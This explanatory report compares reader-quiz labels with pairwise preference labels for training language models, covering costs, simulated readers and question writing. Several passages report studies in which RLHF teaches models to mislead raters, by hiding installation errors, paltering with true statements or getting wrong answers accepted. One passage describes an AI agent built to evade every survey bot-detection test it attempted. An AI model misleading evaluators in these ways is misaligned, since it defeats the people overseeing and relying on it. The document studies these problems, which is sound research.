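# What reader-quiz labels cost, and whether simulated readers can replace people

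## What is a reader-quiz label, and how does it differ from a preference label?

A reader-quiz label is a score for an AI-written answer, based on what people believe after reading it. The readers take a short factual quiz, and the score depends on how many of them pick a false option. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have long relied on another kind of label, the pairwise preference label. A person sees two answers to the same question, and the label records which one they think is better. This takes far less of people's time than a quiz, but a quiz can catch an answer that leaves readers believing something false even though every sentence in it is true.

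Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a certain supplement prevents colds. The chatbot replies that in a trial with 400 participants, the people who took the supplement had shorter colds. This is true, but the reply leaves out that they had just as many colds as the other participants, which is what the user wanted to know. A fact-checker going line by line will find nothing to correct, but some readers will conclude that the supplement prevents colds.

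*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading messages in public debate, defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant, whether or not the individual statements are literally true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use the older word "paltering" for misleading people with literally true statements. Their example is a sales pitch that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks.

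A summary can also mislead readers without leaving facts out. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 language model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a summary. Each wrote one summary under neutral instructions and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as higher enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts appeared. On a scale where dropping one adverse fact counts as 0.33, the average shift never passed 0.032. The wording shifted much more, by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, and favourable facts tended to come earlier. They counted changes such as a maximum cost of $8,900 becoming "just $8,900". They scored the texts but didn't test readers, so their results don't show how many people such wording would mislead.

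### How preferences become a reward model

Developers usually use preferences to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a rater comparing two responses. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes how raters often mark their choice on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and how developers then commonly reduce the mark to a win for one side. They label the winner "chosen" and the loser "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater liked that response better than the other, so both may be wrong.

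Next, developers train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The standard recipe, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out in full, rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score rA and response B the score rB, then the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

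P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so the scale has no natural zero, and adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

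In the last stage, the main model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the main model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each response's single score has to combine everything a rater might care about. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook *The RLHF Book*, lists helpfulness and honesty among the qualities that the reward model combines.

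### Why a misled rater cannot mark a response down

A rater who has never heard of the trial could read in the supplement reply that colds were shorter, take this to mean that the supplement helps prevent colds, and find the reply clear and useful. The rater can't penalise the reply for misleading them because they don't know they've been misled.

The rater can sometimes spot the omission by comparing the two responses, if the other one mentions that colds were just as frequent. If both leave it out, which is quite possible when the same model wrote both, nothing on the screen shows the rater that it is missing.

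Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out this argument mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a rater sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever option has the higher expected value under that belief. The choice formula is the same as before, except that believed value replaces actual value. In their example, a software assistant hides error messages from a failed installation, and a rater who takes the absence of errors as a good sign prefers it to an honest assistant. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons, and if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater. But a rater who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly would discount the missing errors and get the values right. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, and it surely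 is for people rating a new model on an unfamiliar topic.

Experiments with people also support this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy. But when the reward model imitated earlier human judgments of such answers, evaluators accepted 65.1 percent of wrong answers as correct, up from 41.0 percent before RLHF.

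*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how ratings change when raters learn the outcome. In the study, 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot, each with a requirement such as 8K resolution. Half used a model trained on a simulated customer's immediate ratings, and they rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65. A second model was trained on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome. Its average rating hardly changed (3.69 before, 3.71 after), and its regret rate was 23 percent, compared with 64 percent for the first model.

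Both experiments used small models that are now old, and much of the trouble came from plainly false claims, so they are indirect evidence about replies that contain no false sentence. The *Machine Bullshit* experiments are more direct evidence. Liang and colleagues report that RLHF made paltering more frequent and more harmful, although an AI judge decided what counted as paltering. In the shopping study, people judged the chatbot quite differently once they had the missing fact, which hints at a remedy.

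In a reader quiz, someone who knows the facts writes the answer key, and readers who don't know them answer according to what they believe. A developer could instead give every rater the trial report, but that takes time, and a rater who has read the report can only guess what an ordinary reader would have believed.

### The quiz, step by step

1. A question writer who has read the trial report writes factual questions with known answers. For the supplement, one might be: "Compared with the other participants, how many colds did people taking the supplement have?" The options are "fewer", "about the same number", "more" and "don't know". Test designers call a wrong option a distractor, and here the distractor to watch is "fewer".
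2. The organisers recruit readers who have not seen the response.
3. Each reader reads one response and answers the questions. Nobody reads two responses to the same prompt, since a fuller one would give away the answer.
4. The organisers count the false answers.

The misbelief rate is the share of readers who give a particular false answer. If 55 of 100 readers of the supplement reply choose "fewer", the misbelief rate is 55 percent, but the reply may not have caused all of it. Some readers will have already assumed that supplements prevent colds, others will have guessed, and a few will have clicked without reading.

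Survey researchers who work on advertising disputes have the same difficulty. US courts accept surveys on how consumers understood an allegedly misleading advertisement (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025, *Reference Guide on Survey Research*), and the people who run these surveys commonly add a control group. *Controls in Litigation Surveys*, a guide from the litigation consultancy IMS, gives a worked case in which 30.8 percent of the people who saw the real advertisement gave answers suggesting that it had misled them, compared with 1.6 percent of the control group. The difference, 29.2 percentage points, is the part attributable to the advertisement.

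A response's net misbelief rate is the misbelief rate among its readers minus the rate in a control group that answers the quiz without reading the response. The table continues the invented example and adds a response B, which also mentions that people taking the supplement had just as many colds.

| Group (100 people each, invented figures) | Answered "fewer colds" | Net misbelief rate |
|---|---|---|
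| Read response A, which omits the number of colds | 55% | +25 points |
| Read response B, which includes it | 12% | −18 points |
| Control group, read neither | 30% | |

Response B has a negative rate because it corrected some people who would otherwise have answered wrongly.

Now write pA, pB and pC for the three misbelief rates. The difference between the two net rates is

(pA − pC) − (pB − pC) = pA − pB,

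which is 43 points here with or without the control group. The control rate drops out for the same reason that adding a constant to every score makes no difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer who only wants to rank responses to one prompt can therefore do without a control group, provided that the readers come from the same population and answer the same question. The less misleading response simply becomes the chosen one, and reward-model training goes on as usual.

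An absolute label, which is needed to compare responses across prompts or to set a limit that no response may exceed, requires pC. Suppose 55 percent of people already hold the false belief on a different health question. A response that leaves 55 percent of its readers with that belief has, on balance, neither misled nor corrected anyone, but without a control group it looks as bad as response A.

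IMS describes a slightly different control group, which sees the advertisement with the disputed claim removed. This isolates the effect of that claim, whereas comparison with a group that reads nothing measures the effect of the whole response. In the supplement example, response B can serve as the altered advertisement, and the 43 points measure the effect of the missing clause.

Researchers have already built similar scores, mostly with models as the readers. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) define "belief misalignment" for conversations such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. They subtract the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts at the start from the distance at the end, then divide by the number of things the speaker said. The listener serves as its own control, which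 is easy when the listener is a model. But a person who has just answered a question about the garage will listen for mentions of it, so human quizzes do better with a separate control group.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with those ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements. The sample is small, but it suggests that people judge how deceptive a conversation is more by what the listener ends up believing than by the number of false statements.

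The quiz detects only the false beliefs that somebody thought to ask about. A response that gives no information will have a net misbelief rate near zero, because its readers will answer about as the control group does, so a developer still needs another label for helpfulness.

### What the cost consists of

The cost of reader-quiz labels depends on the work of writing questions, the time each reader spends reading and answering, and the number of readers per response. Each prompt needs its own set of questions, but the same set works for every response to that prompt. Quiz labels differ most from preference labels in the number of readers they need. One rater can produce a usable preference label by reading two responses, but one quiz-taker yields a misbelief rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so a meaningful rate requires many readers. With 50 readers for each of four responses, one prompt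 requires 200 readings, not counting any control group.

### Three ways to use a model as the reader

A simulated reader is a language model that reads the response and answers the quiz in place of a person. This removes most of the reading time and makes extra readers cheap, but a person or a model still has to write the questions. There are three ways to set up a simulated reader, and the model's task is different in each.

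The simplest way to simulate a reader is to let the model answer as itself. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) did this with medical abstracts, asking models the same interpretation questions that human experts had answered in an earlier study. But a quiz label is the share of people who give a particular answer, and the model is only one reader, with its own knowledge and habits. Asking it a hundred times shows how much its answers vary between runs, which may not match how much a hundred people's answers vary.

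The model can also play a described person, such as a retired bus driver who takes vitamins and skims what he reads. By writing many descriptions, the organisers can simulate many readers and calculate what share of them give each answer. In the *RLHS* experiments, Liang and colleagues had a model play the customer to produce their training data. It talked to the chatbot, reasoned about what it had learned, and picked one of three products or none.

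Alternatively, the organisers can show the model the response and the question and ask it to forecast what share of readers will choose each option. It might predict that 50 percent will choose "fewer", 35 percent "about the same number", 5 percent "more" and 10 percent "don't know". The model can be useful without being fooled or acting fooled, because it can identify the omission and still predict that half the readers will miss it.

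*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar setup that is easy to confuse with this one. It starts from a question with a known answer, has a model write a paragraph on the topic, and lets a reader of the paragraph assign a probability to each possible answer. The paragraph's score is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. That reader predicts which answer is true, while the simulated quiz-taker has to predict what people will answer, and the two predictions can differ greatly. For the supplement reply, a wary reader might put 70 percent on "about the same number", because the reply doesn't address the point, and still expect most other people to answer "fewer".

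## How much time and money does each kind of label take, and what does it buy?

A preference label can take a rater ten seconds or a quarter of an hour. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who were comparing long answers to difficult questions. The annotators took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to decide which of two answers was better. When they also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each one, the whole task took 455 seconds, only 9 percent longer.

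The extra work probably added so little because reading already took much of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues wanted hard questions, such as a request for a staff training programme inspired by a restaurant review. For that one, an annotator had to skim the review and read both answers closely. The annotators highlighted about 415 words per answer on average, so a pair of answers probably ran to 800 words or more. At 240 words a minute, reading both takes almost three and a half minutes, half the total time.

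*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures for the human labels used to build a family of reward models. A team of fewer than 20 annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Language models had already sorted the pairs by type and checked many of the factual answers. The annotators gave priority to clear-cut pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay. Even with this help, the team produced only 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the work took about nine months.

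At the slow end, *Modeling human preference* (Butenko) describes a project whose annotators needed 10 to 15 minutes for each pair of answers. They compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and usually wrote two or three sentences to justify each choice. For truthfulness, they had to check the factual claims and give sources. The account appeared on the blog of Toloka, a data-labelling company that supported the project.

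The times differ mainly because the answers varied in length and difficulty and some raters had to take more care than others. Wages also differ, so the table below prices everyone's time at $15 an hour, the rate Xu and Malkin (2026) paid online survey participants in *A Penny for Your Prompts*.

| Task for one pair of answers | Time | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer, mostly clear-cut pairs, with AI help (Liu and colleagues) | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.04 to $1.25 |
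| Choose the better of two long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 7 minutes | $1.75 |
| The same, plus highlights and reasons (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 7.6 minutes | $1.90 |
| Judge on five criteria, with written reasons and fact-checking (Butenko) | 10 to 15 minutes | $2.50 to $3.75 |

### What a more careful preference label buys

More careful checking can make labels more useful. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 points on a set of benchmarks, then added training data that people had checked in one of three ways. The average rose by 0.4 points when the checkers saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had notes drafted by language models on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 when they also had search engines and AI assistants. A label based on a quick look at two answers may therefore be poor value even at ten cents.

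Taking longer doesn't make raters agree, though. CH-Wang and colleagues had all four of their main annotators label the same 100 items. How often they agreed on which answer was better scored 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Each reading produced more training data when a language model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite gave a new pair, with the improved version as the winner. This produced about 10 training pairs from 455 seconds of work, compared with one pair from 419 seconds for a plain choice. People preferred the model trained on the rewrites to the one trained on plain choices, and its lead in Elo rating corresponds to winning about 73 percent of comparisons between the two. The test was small, so the true lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to considerably larger.

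None of this extra work directly measures what a reader ends up believing, and the fact-checking in Butenko's project would not catch an omission like the one in the supplement reply. CH-Wang's annotators were somewhat more likely to notice one, since they had the source document and could tick "too one-sided" as a reason for disliking a passage. But they were told only to skim the document.

Extra questions cost little once someone has done the reading, but preference raters can't take the quiz because they have read both answers, and a quiz needs readers who have seen only one. Reading one answer takes about half as long as reading two, which leaves time for the questions at a price similar to that of a preference label.

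### A quiz on 350 medical summaries

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected both ratings and quiz answers for the same texts and reported what they paid. They took 50 biomedical journal abstracts, each with a human-written plain-language summary, and had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write six more summaries of each. Four prompts each stressed one quality (informativeness, simplicity, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), one stressed all four, and one stressed none. Including the human-written ones, there were 350 summaries.

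Guo and colleagues assigned five crowd workers to each summary. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded people with medical training or graduate-level biology. The 150 participants earned $1 per summary, could do up to 20, and saw only one of the seven versions of any abstract.

Each worker went through the same steps:

1. They read the summary and said how familiar they were with the topic.
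2. They answered three multiple-choice questions, on the study's motivation, methods and main results. A language model had drafted the questions, and the researchers had reviewed them.
3. They rated the summary from 1 to 5 for simplicity and coherence, and answered an easy question about its topic to show that they were paying attention.
4. The summary disappeared, and they wrote down what they remembered.
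5. They saw the summary again, now beside the original abstract, and rated it for informativeness, helpful background and faithfulness.

The ratings differed little between versions. Only one comparison between a GPT-4 version and the human version showed a statistically significant difference, with the GPT-4 summaries written for informativeness scoring lower on background. The summaries GPT-4 wrote for simplicity received the lowest simplicity ratings. GPT-4's summaries scored better than the human-written ones on standard readability formulas, which use measures such as sentence and word length.

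On the quiz, by contrast, readers of the human-written summaries answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly. They did not remember significantly more, so their advantage was in finding or understanding information while the text was in front of them.

This is close to the quiz that a developer would need, but Guo and colleagues counted correct answers, so their results don't show whether any version gave readers a particular false belief. They also had no control group. The human summaries were the shortest on average, which may have made the answers easier to find. Guo and colleagues don't specify which text the model used to draft the questions. If it was the human summary, the questions favored that version.

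### From $1 to $3.81 per reader

Five readers for each of 350 summaries makes 1,750 sets of answers, which would cost $1,750 at $1 each, not counting the platform's fees. Many sets had missing values, so Guo and colleagues used the 1,346 complete ones for their main comparisons. For some analyses, they also removed anyone who failed the attention question or whose completion time fell in the fastest or slowest quarter, which left 459 sets.

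| Stage | Sets of answers | Cost of each, if all 1,750 were paid | Readers per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,750 | $1.00 | 5.0 |
| Complete | 1,346 | $1.30 | 3.8 |
| After the strict filter | 459 | $3.81 | 1.3 |

The price of one usable reading almost quadrupled, from well below the cost of CH-Wang's seven-minute preference label to about twice that cost. A reader-quiz label also needs more than one reading. Guo and colleagues had 1.3 readers per summary, too few to estimate a misbelief rate for an individual text, but they could still compare the seven versions by pooling the readers of all 50 summaries in each.

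The time limits account for much of the loss. Keeping only the middle half of completion times discards about half the data, no matter how well people worked. That leaves about 673 of the 1,346 sets, so the attention question must have removed roughly 214 of those 673, or 32 percent. If people failed the attention question equally often at every speed, using it without the time limits would have left about 918 sets, at $1.91 each.

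For a quiz about false beliefs, the time limits may distort the results as well as waste money. In this study, people who took longer tended to answer more questions correctly, so the slowest quarter probably included some of the most careful readers. The fastest quarter must have included both people who clicked at random and people who skimmed, as many chatbot users do. If the skimmers were removed, a response that misleads only them would look harmless. It makes more sense to remove people for failing an attention question than for being quick.

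It can be hard to tell a poor reader from a careless respondent. In Guo and colleagues' study, people who described themselves as experts had the lowest quiz scores and tended to spend less time on the task. Guo and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. But the study excluded people with medical training, so some of them may have just clicked the first option they saw.

### Do ratings miss what a quiz catches?

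When Guo and colleagues looked at individual readers instead of averages for each version, all five ratings predicted quiz scores. In the strictly filtered data, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a quiz score 0.037 to 0.048 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or about an eighth of a question on a three-question quiz. In the larger set, the difference was 0.026 to 0.040. The calculation allowed for differences between workers and between abstracts, so the link doesn't arise merely because careful people give higher ratings and also answer better. These results support a weaker conclusion than Guo and colleagues' suggestion that ratings may mainly reflect how fluent a text is, rather than how well it informs people.

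The ratings predict comprehension, but too weakly for their averages to separate the versions. If quiz scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a coefficient of 0.04 means a correlation of about 0.13 between ratings and scores. A version that raised scores by 10 percentage points would then raise its average rating by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Each version had about 190 complete sets of ratings, and an average of 190 ratings varies by about 0.07 standard deviations by chance. It would take thousands of ratings to detect the difference that a quiz can detect with a few hundred readers.

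These ratings may even have been better informed than usual, because the workers had two advantages that ordinary preference raters lack. They rated simplicity after trying to answer the questions, which could show them how hard the text was, and they rated faithfulness with the original abstract on the screen.

However, nobody in the study compared two summaries side by side. A rater who did might notice a difference between a human-written and a model-written summary that doesn't show up in separate scores out of 5. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on average ratings, but only indirect evidence against relying on pairwise preferences.

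Guo and colleagues also tried ten automatic scores. After strict filtering, only QAEval predicted quiz results reliably. Its coefficient was 0.039, about the same as for the human ratings. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary, so it works much like a simple simulated reader. Common measures of word overlap with a reference summary did not predict comprehension in that analysis.

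### When the reader is a chatbot

When a crowd worker pastes a quiz into a chatbot, the organisers pay a human rate for a simulated reader's answers. How often this happens depends heavily on where they recruit. Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what 250 participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied from the survey and pasted in long outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. This applied to 8 percent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with academics, and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.

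In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents, which are programs that can complete a whole survey by themselves. They tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught agents but people seldom failed. One test hid an instruction in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see. Another checked for typing that was unnaturally fast or regular. In the in-person group, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five tests. Among online respondents, the share ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk, with five other platforms between 8.6 and 19.6 percent.

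Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, thinks the problem is smaller. In an open letter, he cites his company's comparison of 10 platforms with 5,200 participants, which detected agents in at most 1 percent of cases on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gives the Mechanical Turk figure as 16 percent. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has an interest in the answer, but the results don't necessarily conflict. Zhang and colleagues note that people who look up answers or paste text can also fail their tests, and Xu and Malkin saw no sign of agents, only people pasting from chatbots.

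Copying or pasting is weak evidence by itself, because some people copy a phrase just to look it up. In a pilot study on Prolific, described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the worst source of contaminated answers, closed permanently on September 30 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). A developer who wants to repeat the study by Guo and colleagues will have to recruit elsewhere and may have to pay more than $1 per summary.

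For a reader quiz, AI-written answers do a specific kind of damage. Suppose that a share f of the readers use a chatbot that never picks the false option, and that the true misbelief rate among the others is p. The measured rate is then

(1 − f) × p.

In the supplement example, response A misled 55 percent of its readers. The measured rate would fall to 52 percent if 6 percent of readers used such a chatbot, and to 32 percent if 41 percent did. The gap between responses A and B would shrink from 43 points to 40 and 25 points, respectively. Response A would still come out worse, but the organisers would need more readers to be sure of it.

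Random clicking shrinks the gap in the same way, and it may be the bigger problem in a multiple-choice quiz. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all correctly answered a comprehension question in Xu and Malkin's study, but only 67.4 percent of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9 percent of the other participants. The suspected AI users probably used a chatbot for the questions that required typing and clicked through the rest without much thought. Nearly all of them came from Mechanical Turk, so careless workers on other platforms may behave differently.

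### What screening adds to the bill

Some defences against AI use cost almost nothing. Xu and Malkin asked one group on Prolific not to use AI, and the number of suspected AI users fell from 4 in 50 to none, though a drop that small could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly, because 29.4 percent of that group gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Rejecting people who answered too fast would not have helped either, since the suspected AI users were no faster than anyone else.

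Other checks work only if the reader types something. Prolific offers one that looks for signs of AI use, such as pasting or switching tabs, while a participant answers an open question. In the company's own tests, 98.7 percent of the answers it flagged involved AI, and it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of genuine ones. The check can't be used on a quiz with only multiple-choice questions, so the organisers would have to add an open question. Xu and Malkin asked "What's the shape of a red ball?" Suspected AI users mostly replied with some form of "sphere", and other people with "round" or "circle". At $15 an hour, half a minute of typing costs about 13 cents.

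The organisers then have to replace the readers they reject. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, suspects included, at $1.25 for five minutes. On those terms, a usable reading costs $1.25 divided by the share of readers who pass:

- $1.33 if 6 percent fail, as on Prolific in the tests by Zhang and colleagues
- $1.55 if 19.6 percent fail, as on the Qualtrics panel
- $2.12 if 41 percent fail, as on Mechanical Turk

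Refusing to pay workers suspected of using AI would save money, but it means accusing people on uncertain evidence. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers, found that 44 of 100 had noticed AI-written responses. Of those 44, 17 had rejected submissions, and most had relied on signs such as an AI-like writing style.

On a well-run platform, screening adds perhaps 20 cents to a $1.25 reading, far less than the strict filter added in the study by Guo and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues expect that keeping online data reliable may cost more in future. They also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and after repeated adjustments it evaded every test it attempted. The agent took 22.5 minutes on a survey that people finished in 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Using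 such an agent to cheat will become profitable once it costs less to run than the quiz pays.

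## Who writes the questions, and how much work is it?

Before anyone can take a reader quiz, somebody has to find out the truth, predict a false conclusion that readers might draw, and write a question that shows whether they have drawn it. Preference labelling doesn't need this preparation, because raters compare two answers by their own standards.

In the supplement example, the question writer must read the trial report and also foresee that people who read about shorter colds will assume there were fewer colds. The writer could draw dozens of accurate questions about doses, ages and dates from the report, but none of them would show that response A misleads anyone.

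### One useful question and two useless ones

The table shows the share of people who would give a false answer to each of three questions. The figures are invented, and those for the first question are the same as before.

| Question | Read A (omits the number of colds) | Read B (includes it) | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compared with the other participants, how many colds did people taking the supplement have?" | 55% | 12% | 30% |
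| "Although their colds were shorter, did people taking the supplement still have as many colds as the others?" | 14% | 9% | 13% |
| "How did the supplement affect the length of people's colds?" | 4% | 4% | 25% |

The middle question includes the fact that response A left out, so most people say yes whatever they have read, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 43 points to 5.

The question about how long colds last doesn't test for the false belief. Both responses contain the answer, so both get the same score. Worse, response A gets a net misbelief rate of −21 points, as if it had corrected people, and it did correct them about how long colds last.

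Designers of reading tests have rules against giveaways. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) tells writers to mark the passage that contains the answer and then write four options: the correct answer, a plausible misunderstanding of that passage, something taken from another part of the text, and something plausible that the text doesn't support. For a quiz about omissions, the writer has to mark the passage in the trial report, because response A doesn't contain it, and consider what someone who never saw it would believe.

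Even professional questions are often easy to guess. Berzak and colleagues trained a language model on questions from RACE, a large collection of English exams from Chinese schools, without showing it the texts. It got 47 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. A model trained the same way on their own questions got 37 percent. The options themselves can also give away the answer. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that correct options in science exams tend to be the ones people write about most. Always choosing the option written about most scored up to 9 percent above random guessing.

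*Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (Säuberli and Clematide, 2024) proposes checking questions by subtracting the share of correct answers people give without the text from the share they give with it. The difference is large for a good reading question, because people need to read the text to answer it.

This check would throw out the best question in a reader quiz if the organisers ran it on a misleading response. Suppose that 45 percent of the control group correctly answer "about the same number", but only 25 percent of response A's readers do. In a school test, that difference of −20 points would mean that the question is broken, but here it means that response A is misleading. The organisers should run the check with the trial report, or with response B, as the text.

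### What test questions cost

The cheapest published questions come from research datasets, whose writers work from a text that contains all the answers. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) reports that crowd workers earned $2.00 per question, for about eight minutes' work. Five other workers then answered each question, and each was paid 40 cents per answer, which doubled the cost.

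For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired freelance writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching. A writer took around 50 minutes to read an article of up to 6,000 words and write ten questions about it. Each question cost $2.10 to write, but $9.10 once the team had paid people to check the questions and discarded the 12 percent that failed.

Experts take much longer. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025), doctors spent 96 hours planning, writing, reviewing and correcting 100 questions for an emergency medicine exam in Hong Kong, or 58 minutes per question.

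Questions for national tests cost much more. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) reviews the costs of the main US survey of what schoolchildren know. A multiple-choice question costs $1,000 to $2,500 to write and review, and about half of all new questions fail when pupils try them out. The trial adds $25,000 or more per question, although that figure probably includes some of the programme's fixed costs. Other testing programmes typically spend between a few hundred dollars and $3,000 per question, including trials.

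| Who writes the question | Time per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, from a supplied passage (*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*) | 8 minutes | $2.00, or $4.00 with checking |
| Freelance writers, from a long article (Pang and colleagues) | 5 minutes | $2.10, or $9.10 with checking and discards |
| GPT-4o, with doctors reviewing (Law and colleagues) | 15 minutes | $24.50, if a doctor's hour costs $100 |
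| Doctors (Law and colleagues) | 58 minutes | $96, at the same rate |
| US national school survey (National Academies) | | $1,000 to $2,500, before trials |

A quiz question about a health claim probably costs tens of dollars to write. The crowd workers' prices are too low because the writer has to find and understand the trial report, but the question need not cost as much as the doctors' questions because the result doesn't affect anyone's medical career. Three questions at the doctors' rate would cost $288 per prompt.

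### Letting a model write the first draft

Law and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write 100 questions for the same exam. Total time fell from 96 hours to 24.5. Nearly all the saving came from writing, which fell from 71 hours to 2. Review fell only from 17 hours to 15, because somebody still had to read every question and check its answer. *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools*, which covers teaching in the health professions, reports that educators needed 30 to 60 minutes to produce questions and ChatGPT needed 5 to 15, but all of ChatGPT's questions needed editing.

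The reviewers found factual errors in 6 of the model's questions and 4 of the doctors'. They judged that 84 of the model's questions required only remembering or understanding, compared with 56 of the doctors'. Answering a question about a false inference usually takes more than recall. But Law and colleagues hadn't asked the model for harder questions, and newer models would probably make fewer errors and write harder questions.

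*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) divided the work this way in a study that comes close to a reader quiz. It used 119 medical reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises the evidence on treatments. Each review had a scientific abstract and an expert-written summary for lay readers. GPT-4o drafted ten questions per review, each with three options, and readers had to tick all the correct ones. Any number of options could be correct, including none. Three medical annotators read the 1,190 drafts and kept four per review, or 476 in total, favouring questions about the study's purpose and results over its methods.

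All three annotators first chose questions for the same ten reviews, and their agreement was 41.10 percent. This is a Jaccard overlap, the number of questions both people chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If two annotators each pick four questions and have two in common, they have picked six different questions, so the overlap is 2/6, or 33 percent. With three in common, it is 3/5, or 60 percent. Two people each picking four at random from ten drafts would average 27 percent. If the reported figure is an average over pairs of annotators, they did better than chance, but not by much.

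Chan and colleagues point out that several selections of questions can be equally valid. That is true for a test of general comprehension, but it is more worrying for a quiz about false beliefs, where keeping or dropping one question may change whether a response looks harmless or misleading. The annotators discussed and settled their differences on the ten shared reviews, but a single person chose the questions for each of the other 109.

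### What the readers in RELAY learned

Chan and colleagues recruited lay readers on Prolific. Of the 83 who finished the first stage, 50 completed all six texts. They took 88 minutes on average and earned $8 an hour, which comes to $11.73 per person, or $1.96 per text. At the $15 an hour used earlier, each text would cost $3.67. The main comparison left out another 69 readings, almost a fifth of the total, from people who dropped out.

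Each reader began with three of the expert-written summaries. For the other three reviews, readers asked a chatbot at least three questions, and a model then wrote them a personal summary based on the conversation. They scored 9.03 out of 12 on the expert summaries and 9.83 on the personal ones, a difference of 0.80 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). On the personal summaries, 27 readers scored higher and 13 scored lower.

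Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could explain some of the gain. Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either half, which counts against this but doesn't rule it out. The design also can't separate any practice effect from the effects of two other differences: the personal summaries were shorter, at 285 words against 398, and the readers had already discussed the study with a chatbot.

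A more serious problem is that the model writing the personal summaries had the quiz questions. Chan and colleagues told it to include whatever a careful reader would need to answer every question correctly, and to avoid statements that would support a wrong answer. The expert summaries also contained the answers, since GPT-4o had drafted the questions to be answerable from them, but their writers hadn't known what to emphasise. The gain may therefore mainly show that people do better on a quiz when the summary they read was written to help them answer it.

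Readers also rated each summary on nine qualities, and the ratings barely correlated with their quiz scores (at most 0.08 in either direction). That fits the weak relationship Guo and colleagues found earlier, but with 50 people, a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily go unnoticed.

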